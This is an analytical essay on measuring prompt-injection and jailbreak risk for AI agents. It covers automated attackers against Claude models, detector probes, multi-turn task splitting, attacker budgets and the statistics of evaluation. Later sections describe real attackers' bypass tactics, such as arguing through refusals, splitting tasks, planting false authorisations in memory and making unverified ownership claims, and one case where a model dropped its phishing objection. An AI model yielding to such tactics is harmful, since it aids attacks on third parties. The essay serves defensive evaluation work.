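Anthropic ran a more demanding test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and techniques learned from human red teamers. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones on the same scenarios. Training on the exact tasks gives Shade an advantage that few real attackers have, but it is also at a disadvantage because it has not trained against the models it is attacking.

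Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan later produced a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows both versions' results with extended thinking, first as the share of attempts that succeeded and then as the number of scenarios broken at least once. The "probes" are detectors that check each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

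| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Original Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31/40 | 2.05%, 18/40 | 56.87%, 38/40 | 12.80%, 36/40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31/40 | 2.42%, 20/40 | 86.87%, 40/40 | 34.09%, 39/40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27/40 | 0.39%, 11/40 | 90.93%, 40/40 | 18.21%, 40/40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30%, 7/40 | 0.09%, 5/40 | 19.47%, 36/40 | 15.76%, 35/40 |

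The original Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 an average of about 24 times per broken scenario, or in 12% of its attempts there. Probes removed 78% of the successful attempts but protected only 13 of the 31 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to get past the detector. For Opus 5 under the stronger attack, probes cut the attack's success rate per attempt by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but protected no scenarios.

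An 80% cut in the attack success rate means about 80% fewer victims when an attacker sends one injection to each of many users, but it only delays an attacker who keeps trying against a single target. At an 18% success rate, that attacker needs between five and six attempts on average to succeed.

Extra training for the attacker affected success rates more than any difference between the models. Opus 5's attempt-level attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. A developer who had only the first set of results could reasonably have thought that attacks on Opus 5 rarely succeeded. Opus 5 resisted the original Shade better than Fable 5.1 did, but the stronger version less well. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful because Gray Swan optimised it on the test scenarios, but plans to use it as its main coding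 test.

### The model that answered

Most of the replies recorded for Fable 5.1 in the coding test came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier in Anthropic's products passes requests related to cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, and injected instructions in coding scenarios often look like cyberattacks. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of them. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded in any of them.

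The same happened with the stronger Shade. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were among these, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% on them. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is much more resistant than the headline figures suggest, but the two models received different kinds of requests, because the classifier probably sent the most obviously malicious ones to Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would send the same attacks to both models with the classifier switched off. The classifier was a safeguard against misuse by users, but it also made injection by third parties easier. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a user of the product, since an attack that gets through the fallback model does the same damage.

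On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference. Opus 4.8 handled 23% of the runs, and attacks succeeded in one of its 1,653 runs, compared with four of 5,471 for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models. If those included Opus 4.8, the fallback in the coding test would have given Shade a target it had been trained against. Anthropic does not name those models, so this is a guess.

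### No tool is always the weakest

In computer use, the original Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 it succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Anthropic considers the differences between the two models, in both successful attempts and scenarios, too small to separate from noise. The probes had no effect on either model. Against Fable 5, Shade succeeded in 2.50% of attempts and in six scenarios.

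These results can be set beside the earlier ones to see which kind of tool is the most dangerous.

| Test | Coding | Computer use | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition, all models, share of attempts | 2.51% | 3.13% | 4.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, success within 200 attempts | 0% | 78.6% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 0.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
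| Claude Fable 5.1, original Shade, share of attempts | 9.26% | 0.07% | not given |

Computer use was the most vulnerable setting for Opus 4.6 and for Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1, coding was the most vulnerable, largely because of the fallback. In the competition, attacks through ordinary tools succeeded most often overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable to computer-use attacks (16.2% of attempts) than to tool-use attacks (8.9%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding attacks succeeded least often because they had built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

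The effect of extended thinking also varies. In computer use, it reduced the original Shade's success on Opus 5 from 3.57% of attempts to 0.18%. In coding, it reduced the stronger Shade's success on Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but success on Opus 5 was slightly higher with thinking (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). A result for one combination of tool, model and thinking setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

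### When the test changes and the model does not

The attack success rate reported for Opus 5 more than doubled between two of Anthropic's reports. At the model's release, the rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% in the later report on Fable 5.1.

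The newer version of the test has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which Anthropic could include because it left out some older models. This implies that the earlier version had 28 scenarios and 1,134 attacks. Gray Swan also ran the newer tests with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, so some replies came from a fallback model. The published figures do not separate the effects of these two changes. Comparing Opus 5's 4.8% with the old figure of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 would suggest that Opus 5 had barely improved, although on the same version of the test its attack success rate was almost two-thirds lower.

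The coding results changed much more. In June 2026, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, gave a success rate of 0.41% of attempts in a test with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). In the report on Fable 5.1, Fable 5 scored 9.70%. The fallback to Opus 4.8 explains much of the increase, because Anthropic had not included it before and it supplied 99% of Fable 5's valid responses in the new test. But Opus 4.8 scored only 2.09% in June, so the fallback alone should not have produced a rate of nearly 10%. Either the attacks had become stronger or the classifier sent Opus 4.8 an unusually dangerous selection of requests.

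Simple mistakes can also change a score. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" for earlier reports had used extended thinking, because it is on by default in the newest models. Anthropic corrected this in the report on Fable 5.1.

Attack success against browser agents depends heavily on safeguards. The Decoder's article reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic later tested 110 scenarios, making ten attempts at each with attacks that red teamers had developed on Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in ten. With "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded against either model. An attacker must then get malicious input past the probes and the resulting action past the classifier, and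 these attacks were not designed to evade either. An adaptive attacker that could practise against auto mode would be a harder test.

### Instructions that arrive through the user

Later Claude models have improved again on most measures. According to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a similar advance for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

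Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than before, but it has become worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste into the conversation, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Pasted text is difficult for any model because a third party may have written it, yet it arrives in the user's own message, which an agent is supposed to obey. Tests that examine only tool results would miss this decline.

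This matters for long conversations because an agent that lacks a detail, such as an invoice number or a delivery address, will often stop and ask for it. ASPI, a test of prompt injection in agents, treats this pause as a new route for attack, one that doesn't arise in tests where the opening request is complete. The user might answer by copying a paragraph from the attacker's email. Asking is usually safer when an agent is unsure of its task, but developers who want agents to ask more often also have to test what happens after the user answers.

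Longer conversations also expose the agent to more untrusted material. An agent that reads 15 web pages during one task gives a third party up to 15 places to plant an injection. These attempts are not independent, because all the pages end up in the same context. Noticing one injection may make the agent more suspicious of the next, or several injections that agree may seem more credible than one. The 2026 competition could not measure these effects because it allowed only one injection and one turn. Dziemian and colleagues list multi-step attacks as a subject for future rounds.

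### Users who spread a harmful task over many turns

The user may also be the attacker in a long conversation with an agent. STING, an automated method for testing multi-turn misuse, applies gradual escalation to agents that use tools. It breaks an illegal goal into a sequence of steps and gives the attacker model a harmless persona that explains why someone might want those steps done. The attacker then requests one step at a time and adapts each message to what the agent did, while a judge tracks which steps the agent has completed.

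On tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, agents completed substantially more of the illegal work when STING split each task into steps than when they received the whole task in one prompt. Splitting a task gives the attacker an advantage that does not exist in a chat, because each tool call produces a result, such as a list of names or a draft message, that the next request can build on without stating the final goal. An agent that refuses the last step may already have done most of the work.

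Some of the gap between STING and a single prompt may come from extra tries, as with chatbots. To isolate the effect of the conversation, a tester could give the agent each step in a new session, with the files and results from earlier steps but not the conversation. If agents then completed just as much of the task, the attacker's advantage would come from dividing the work, and limiting conversation length would do little to stop it.

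## What attacker budget an evaluation should assume

In published tests of agents that use tools, attackers have had between one and 200 attempts, and this limit can matter as much as the choice of model. The limit reflects an assumption about what a real attacker can do, so a tester should base it on a description of that attacker.

### From the attacker to the budget

The description of the attacker has to cover who is attacking, what feedback they see, whether they can practise on a copy of the target, how many victims they can reach, and what makes them stop. These details differ between a user attempting a jailbreak and a third party planting an injection.

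| | Jailbreaking user | Third party | What it sets in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Every reply | Usually nothing from the victim | Whether the attack can adapt to the target |
| Practice | On the real product | On a copy, such as the attacker's own account | Queries allowed before the measured attempts |
| Reach | One success is enough, and other users can copy it | One message can reach many agents | Number of different deployments tested |
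| What stops them | A ban, the cost, or an easier alternative | A filter that blocks the message, or a lack of new victims | The stopping rule |

A user who attacks an agent rehearses and attacks in the same place, so an evaluation can set one limit on attempts. For a third-party attacker, it should set separate limits on the queries available for rehearsal and the messages that reach victims.

A test that allows 200 attempts per scenario and counts any success does not separate live attempts from rehearsals. It fairly describes a user who has 200 tries. As an injection test, it could represent an attacker who sends 200 emails to the same person, which is unlikely, or one who rehearses 200 times and sends only the best version. Rehearsal is realistic, but the tester then also needs to know how often the best version works on a new mailbox, which scenario-level success does not measure.

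### Cheap queries, transfer and reach

Queries are cheap enough for almost any attacker to make hundreds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a single-turn attempt with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs 3.6 cents, and 200 attempts cost $7.20. Multi-turn conversations cost more because the input at each turn includes the earlier messages and replies. With 200-token messages and 500-token replies, ten turns use 33,500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, which cost about 47 cents. Two hundred such conversations cost about $94, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens.

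When the attacker is the user, low token prices are a strong argument for assuming a large attempt limit. The most heavily defended models are a partial exception, because finding an approach that works can cost far more than the queries, as FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate for a universal jailbreak suggests. When the attacker is a third party, low prices justify assuming a large rehearsal budget but not many attempts on each victim, because the attacker cannot query a stranger's email agent directly.

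The fact that attacks transfer is a reason to assume a large budget for both attackers. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 1,000 attempts to find, every other user can succeed with it on the first attempt. A third party depends on transfer because they practice the attack on something other than the victim's agent. In the 2026 public competition, attacks found on weak models rarely worked on the strongest ones. But an attacker who can pay for access to the model behind the victim's agent only has to transfer the attack from one deployment of that model to another.

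The number of people an attacker can reach matters mainly when the attacker is a third party. Even if only 0.1% of agents obey a malicious email, sending it to 1,000 people gives a 63% chance of at least one victim. This justifies testing the same injection on many mailboxes, which is a different test from making many attempts on one mailbox.

### Anthropic's case for a smaller budget

In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic calls its coding and computer-use tests with Shade "deliberately permissive", because real attackers rarely know the target deployment, and they risk detection with each retry.

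Anthropic makes this argument about injections. The part about unknown deployments does not extend to users, because anyone with an account on a public chatbot can examine the deployment by using it. The developer's hidden instructions may also leak. According to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, within hours of the model's release, a jailbreak researcher published what he described as its system prompt.

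How much a third-party attacker knows about an agent depends on the product. An attacker who targets a popular email agent can subscribe to it and learn its tools, its instructions and most of its safeguards, but still does not know what else is in the victim's mailbox or what the victim will ask. That uncertainty lowers the success rate, but perhaps not by much, since the attacks that CAISI's red teamers developed on office tasks also worked in three other environments. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for an agent that a company built for itself, with private tools that outsiders cannot access.

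A tester can measure how much this ignorance hinders an attacker by developing attacks on one set of scenarios and counting how often they succeed on another. Both CAISI and Google have done this. Reducing the number of attempts is a poor substitute, because attacking a familiar target in three tries is a different problem from attacking an unfamiliar one in 200.

A test can also favor the attacker in other ways. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always encounters the injection. On the real web, an agent may never open the attacker's page. If it opened the page in one task out of ten, the success rate per task would be a tenth of the measured rate. The same test includes a configuration without safeguards, which is useful for comparing models but does not reflect what an attacker would face, because the product, Claude Cowork, always runs its injection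 detectors.

### When detection ends the attack

The risk of detection can be put into a simple model. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the provider catches each failure with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out. After a failure that nobody notices, the attacker is back at the starting point. The chance $P$ of succeeding before being caught therefore satisfies

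$$P = p+(1-p)(1-d)P,$$

which gives

$$P = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With a limit of $k$ attempts, the chance is

$$P_k = P\left[1-\big((1-p)(1-d)\big)^k\right].$$

The table shows the results for $p=1\%$, with no detection and with $d=5\%$.

| Attempts allowed | No detection | 5% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 16.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 16.8% |
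| No limit | 100% | 16.8% |

With detection, the attacker's chance of success never exceeds about 17%, however many attempts the test allows. Attackers make an average of only 17 attempts before succeeding or being shut out. Under these assumptions, a test that reported an 87% success rate after 200 attempts would overstate the risk about fivefold, as Anthropic's argument implies.

The ceiling depends on the ratio of $p$ to $d$, so a tenfold increase in $p$ cancels out a tenfold increase in $d$. If $p$ is 1%, keeping $P$ to 5% would require catching 19% of failed attempts. Even if every failed attempt is caught, the attacker still has a 1% chance of success, because the first attempt may succeed.

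As with ASR@k, using an average $p$ when goals differ overestimates success. If half the goals have a $p$ of 2% and the other half cannot be broken, average success is 14.5%, not the 17% that the average $p$ gives. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises with each attempt.

The most doubtful assumption is that being caught ends the attack. If a banned user can open new accounts, and the provider cannot connect them to the old one, the chance of success with $m$ accounts is $1-(1-P)^m$, where $P$ is the chance that one account succeeds before it is banned. If each attempt has a $p=1\%$ chance of success and a $d=5\%$ chance of detection, this is 52% for four accounts and 84% for ten. Twelve accounts last for about 200 attempts on average and give an 89% chance, close to the 87% that 200 attempts would give without detection.

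Detection therefore mainly increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. If the provider caught 20% of failed attempts, an account would last for about five attempts, and 200 attempts would use up about 42 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if every account requires a verified identity, but a minor one if an email address is enough. A chatbot test could report the number of accounts used alongside the number of attempts.

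Rehearsal breaks the model in a different way, because failures on a private copy never reach the victim's monitoring. Suppose rehearsal raises $p$ on the real target from 1% to 50%. That is plausible for a faithful copy, since at least half of the competition's successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. With $d=5\%$, the attacker's chance of success rises from 17% to 95%. Raising $d$ to 50% would cut that chance to 2% without rehearsal, but only to 67% with it. OpenAI's GPT-Red rehearsed on such a copy before attacking the live vending agent.

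Against a mass email, detection works on the message instead of the account. If the provider blocks an injection everywhere as soon as one agent flags it, the expected number of victims before the block is

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)d},$$

or about 0.2 when $p=1\%$ and $d=5\%$. If the block comes only after 1,000 agents have read the email, the expected number is ten. The speed of the response thus matters as much as the detection rate, and tests that count successes one mailbox at a time do not measure it.

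Nobody has published a reliable value of $d$ for jailbreaks or injections, but large campaigns can attract attention. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time, but the total does not show how many prompts arrived before the systems reacted. An attacker who needs 50 attempts at one harmful request would be much less conspicuous.

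Stricter safeguards also block legitimate users. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a breach in July 2026 in which the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, an AI company, refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. A provider that banned accounts after every suspicious request would shut out many such users, so a tester should not assume a high $d$ without measuring the resulting false alarms.

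### What real attackers' logs show

Logs of real misuse can show whether attackers usually stop after a failed attempt. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses prompt histories from computers on which attackers had run coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed these files by accident and mostly used closed models. A closed model's provider can, in principle, monitor every query.

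Attackers often continued after a model refused. One was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model began refusing only after it had supplied the basic functions, and the attacker kept arguing through a long series of refusals. Another was looking for weaknesses in a Telegram app and, when the model refused, switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

The detection formula does not hold when a user switches models, because the first provider cannot detect attempts made on another provider's model. Switching also limits how many attempts a sensible user will make, since there is no need to try a well-defended model 200 times if a weaker one can do the task. Evaluations should therefore assume the largest jailbreak budget for harmful tasks that only the most capable models can perform. A third party attacking someone else's agent cannot switch models, because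 only the victim's agent can read the victim's email.

Attackers also divided their work so that there was little to detect. Cisco Talos found risky tasks split across several sessions and files. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus used more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective, and worded the instructions neutrally. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. If the individual requests look harmless, few of them fail and $d$ is close to zero. A limit on conversation length would not have stopped these operators, so a realistic test should let one attempt span several conversations.

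In another case, an online fraudster used the assistant's persistent memory to declare all targets "pre-approved" and instruct the model not to refuse, so each new session began with the false authorisation in place. Tests that clear the memory before every attempt do not cover this attack.

Some attackers needed almost no budget. The most common methods included claiming to own the target, or describing the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. In one bulk-mail operation, the model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then withdrew its objection after a single unverified claim that the recipients were the operator's own users. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, notes that models from more than one company had this weakness. A test should therefore report success after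 one and two attempts as well as after 200, because the result after 200 attempts alone would not show whether a model complies after one simple claim.

People who leave their logs exposed are probably less careful than other attackers, so the sample is biased. A log on the attacker's own computer records the model's refusals but not what the provider noticed. The cases therefore show several ways to continue after a refusal, but they don't provide an estimate of $d$ or of how often banned users return. They involve misuse by users, so they don't show how third parties rehearse injections.

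### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A popular system may receive millions of attacks, far more than a tester can send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict what will happen at that scale from a few hundred or a few thousand queries, even if none of them has succeeded.

The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A jailbreak prompt that appears to fail may still work once in 10,000 replies. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries will then be roughly $Q(n)$.

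Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls exponentially at the top end:

$$\log P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. Setting this share equal to $1/n$ and converting the score back to a probability gives a power law,

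$$-\log Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-c},$$

where $c=-1/a$ and $A=e^{b/a}$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in a thousand. The base-10 logarithm of the probability halves from −6 to −3, and under the power law it would halve again with each tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then work about 3% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 18%. From this pattern, a tester who saw no successes in 1,000 queries could learn that a larger deployment would probably encounter a usable jailbreak.

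This forecast suits a deployment in which one serious failure matters, because it depends on the most dangerous queries, whereas the power law for repeated attempts depends on the hardest requests.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts for two Claude models and their untuned base versions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

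They also predicted the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries succeeds when the model replies once to each:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance that at least one query succeeds is the more useful quantity for an email sent to many agents. It can be high even if no single query works reliably, because small probabilities add up. Estimates from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by the equivalent of a factor of 20 on average.

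Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled many complete replies and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would work more than half the time. This method takes much more compute because each query must be sampled 100 times or more, and a keyword is still only a rough sign that a reply contains useful instructions.

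The method assumes that the deployment will receive the same kinds of queries as the test, only more of them. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude and used attackers who did not adapt. An attacker who learns from replies may move towards queries that are missing from the test sample, so a forecast from 1,000 unguided queries could be far too low. The models they tested also date from 2024, and nobody has shown that the same curve fits agents with today's safeguards.

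A tester could partly restore the assumption by treating each complete adaptive search as one sample. The tester would run the same search program many times from fresh starts, replay each finished attack to estimate how often it works, and extrapolate the curve to larger numbers of searches. The forecast would then cover many attackers using that program, but not an attacker who carries lessons from one search to the next or invents a better method.

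### What to report about a budget

Testers have not agreed on a common budget. A single model card reports results after 15, 10 and 200 attempts in different tests. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Anthropic does not attribute the attempt limits in its injection tests to either. VentureBeat points out that other developers do not separate their injection results by setting, such as coding or browsing.

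Because any single limit is open to dispute, a curve is more useful than one rate. A reader who accepts Anthropic's argument can look at the result after one or ten attempts, and a reader who expects determined attackers can look at 200. The curve need not cost anything extra. If a static attack succeeded in $c_i$ of $n$ attempts at scenario $i$, the same log gives every point up to $n$:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

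For an adaptive attack, the order of attempts matters, so the tester has to record when each success occurred and repeat the whole search several times.

An evaluation should report its attack success curve with the turn limit, the feedback given to the attacker, the stopping rule, the number of rehearsal queries, the active safeguards, and whether deleted messages count towards the limit. The budgets below are judgements, but each follows from a description of the attacker.

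| | Public chatbot | Email agent | Internal coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Any user | Outside sender | Outsider who plants text in a public software package |
| Feedback | Every reply | Full output in rehearsal, none from victims | Full output in rehearsal, none from the company |
| Rehearsal | None needed | 1,000 queries on practice mailboxes | 200 queries on a stand-in built on the same model |
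| Turn limit | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Measured attempts | 200 per goal | 1 on each of 3,000 new mailboxes | 10 per scenario |
| Stopping rule | First confirmed success, or 200 attempts | Send to every mailbox, and record the first alert | First success or first alert |
| Curve | ASR after 1, 10, 50 and 200 attempts, for limits of 1, 5 and 20 turns | Share of mailboxes compromised after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 rehearsal queries | Success after 1, 3 and 10 attempts |

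For the chatbot, 200 conversations of 20 turns would cost about $300 per goal at Fable 5.2's prices, with the same message lengths as before, which a motivated individual can afford. Testing 100 goals in full could cost $30,000, so a tester with less money could make ten attempts at every goal and 200 at a random sample of the goals. If the provider monitors accounts, the tester should run the attack with monitoring on, replace each account that the monitor flags, and also report how success changes with the number of accounts used.

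The email test needs many mailboxes because the attacker's gain depends on a small success rate. If an injection fails in 300 independent tests, then at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten victims per 1,000 recipients. Three thousand failures lower that limit to 0.1%, or one victim per 1,000. The mailboxes and the users' requests have to differ in realistic ways, because 3,000 near-copies would give little more information than one. In some tests, the user should paste part of the email into the conversation, since an agent may trust that text more.

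For the internal coding agent, the attacker has fewer chances and knows less, so ten attempts are a reasonable main case. An alert ends the test because the company's staff would investigate. But one success could let the attacker run programs with a developer's access, and private instructions can leak. The tester should therefore add a second curve for an attacker who rehearses on an exact copy of the agent, a setup close to Anthropic's permissive test. The gap between the two curves estimates how much of the agent's security depends on secrecy.

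An employee who wants to misuse the coding agent is a different kind of attacker and needs a separate test, with many turns and full feedback. The detection formula is also most likely to hold in this case, because an employee can't open a new account after being caught. If the company catches 5% of failed attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the 17% ceiling is a better estimate of the risk than ASR@200.

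## What single-turn checks in continuous integration can and cannot show

A test that allows 200 conversations of 20 turns per goal is too slow and expensive to repeat whenever a developer edits a prompt. Teams may change their systems many times a day, so they use a much smaller CI check to decide whether to accept each change.

In a typical check, a team keeps a fixed set of perhaps 200 attack prompts, taken from public benchmarks or from attacks that worked on earlier versions of the agent. After each change, a program sends every prompt to the new version in a separate conversation and collects one reply. A judge scores the replies, and the program blocks the change if the number of successful attacks exceeds a threshold.

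A single-turn check of 200 prompts costs only about $7 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, plus the cost of the judge. Because the prompts and the judge stay the same between runs, any large change in the score probably comes from the system. This makes the check good at catching regressions, such as a deleted safety instruction that lets an old attack work again.

A check that runs only after the team's own changes can miss a regression. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, Bhardwaj (2026) imagines a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has silently updated the model. The team changed nothing, so the check did not run. Running it on a schedule as well would catch the regression.

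Chance also affects the score. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least ten samples per prompt for deployment decisions. Sampling at temperature zero reduced the problem but did not remove it, and it can make the test less realistic if users receive replies generated at a higher temperature.

A check that blocks a change whenever any attack succeeds would block many harmless changes. If each of 200 attack prompts has a 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed in 87% of runs. Blocking only after five or more successes reduces false alarms to 5% of runs. If a change triples the true success rate to 3%, this rule catches it 72% of the time.

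### What no successes in 200 trials proves

Suppose that none of the 200 attacks succeeds. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. It falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The 95% upper bound on $p$ is 1.5%, because a model with a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of trials.

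This bound applies to one attempt. If $p$ is 1.5%, the formula for repeated attempts gives about a 78% chance of at least one success within 100 independent attempts. The clean result rules out frequent failures, but it is compatible with both this rate and a model that never breaks, so it does not show whether the model would resist a persistent attacker.

After $n$ trials with no successful attack, the upper bound on the chance of success within $k$ attempts is $1-0.05^{k/n}$. The table shows how quickly this bound rises with $k$.

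| Trials, all clean | Upper bound, 1 attempt | Upper bound, 10 attempts | Upper bound, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight evaluation sets, the largest of which has 2,100. Even if no attack succeeds on that set, the result cannot rule out a 13% chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts.

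Kaur argues that clean results are still useful evidence when failures are fairly common. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it should considerably change the mind of a tester deciding between those rates. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%. A check of a few hundred prompts can support a claim about ordinary misuse, where failures may be common, much better than a claim about a rare catastrophic failure.

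These bounds also assume that the judge detects every success. If it misses a fifth of successful attacks, 200 trials with no detected successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 1.9%.

### Varied scenarios and repeated prompts

The 78% figure comes from assuming that every scenario is equally hard. A CI check usually sends 200 different prompts once each, so the 1.5% is a bound on their average success rate. The bound still holds when the prompts differ in difficulty, because for a given average, a run with no successful attacks is most likely when every prompt is equally likely to succeed.

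The share of situations that break within 100 attempts, however, depends on how the weakness is distributed. Suppose the team drew its 200 scenarios at random from all the situations its agent might face. If every situation breaks on 1.5% of attempts, 100 attempts at each will break 78% of them. If 1.5% of situations always break and the others never do, 100 attempts will still break only 1.5%. The check has the same 5% chance of coming out clean in both cases, so a clean result doesn't show which case holds. When the 1.5% is an average over varied scenarios, 78% is therefore an upper limit on the share that 100 attempts will break.

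A weakness concentrated in a few scenarios is not necessarily safer than one spread across many, because an attacker who can choose among scenarios and finds one where the attack always works needs only one attempt. The average success rate is also a poor guide to any particular scenario, because an agent that gives in to an attack half the time will still pass half of all single-reply checks.

Some teams instead send fewer prompts and collect several replies to each. This measures those prompts more accurately but says less about others, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

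$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of replies per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 prompts, ten replies to each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 replies carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. If each prompt always produced the same outcome, they would carry only as much as 20, and the upper bound for the wider population would be 14% instead of 1.5%.

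Prompts written from the same template can be correlated in the same way. Kaur recommends reporting both the number of prompts and the number of replies, and using a statistical model that accounts for the correlation. The design effect is only approximate when successes are rare.

### Old prompts and new attacks

A larger sample of stored prompts does not bound the attack success rate for other kinds of prompts. A model could pass the test by refusing everything that resembles the stored prompts, yet comply with everything else. To extend the bound, the tester has to assume that the stored prompts are a fair sample of the attacks the system will receive.

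The assumption that test prompts are a random sample of possible attacks is especially weak for a regression set, because the team has already used those prompts to improve the system. A prompt often enters the set because it worked once, and the team then changes the system until the prompt fails. A later pass shows that the repair still holds.

Kaur measured how closely AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resemble 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weak evidence about real attacks because the queries came from ordinary use, which attack benchmarks are supposed to differ from. A large public collection of real attack traffic would allow a better comparison, but Kaur knows of none.

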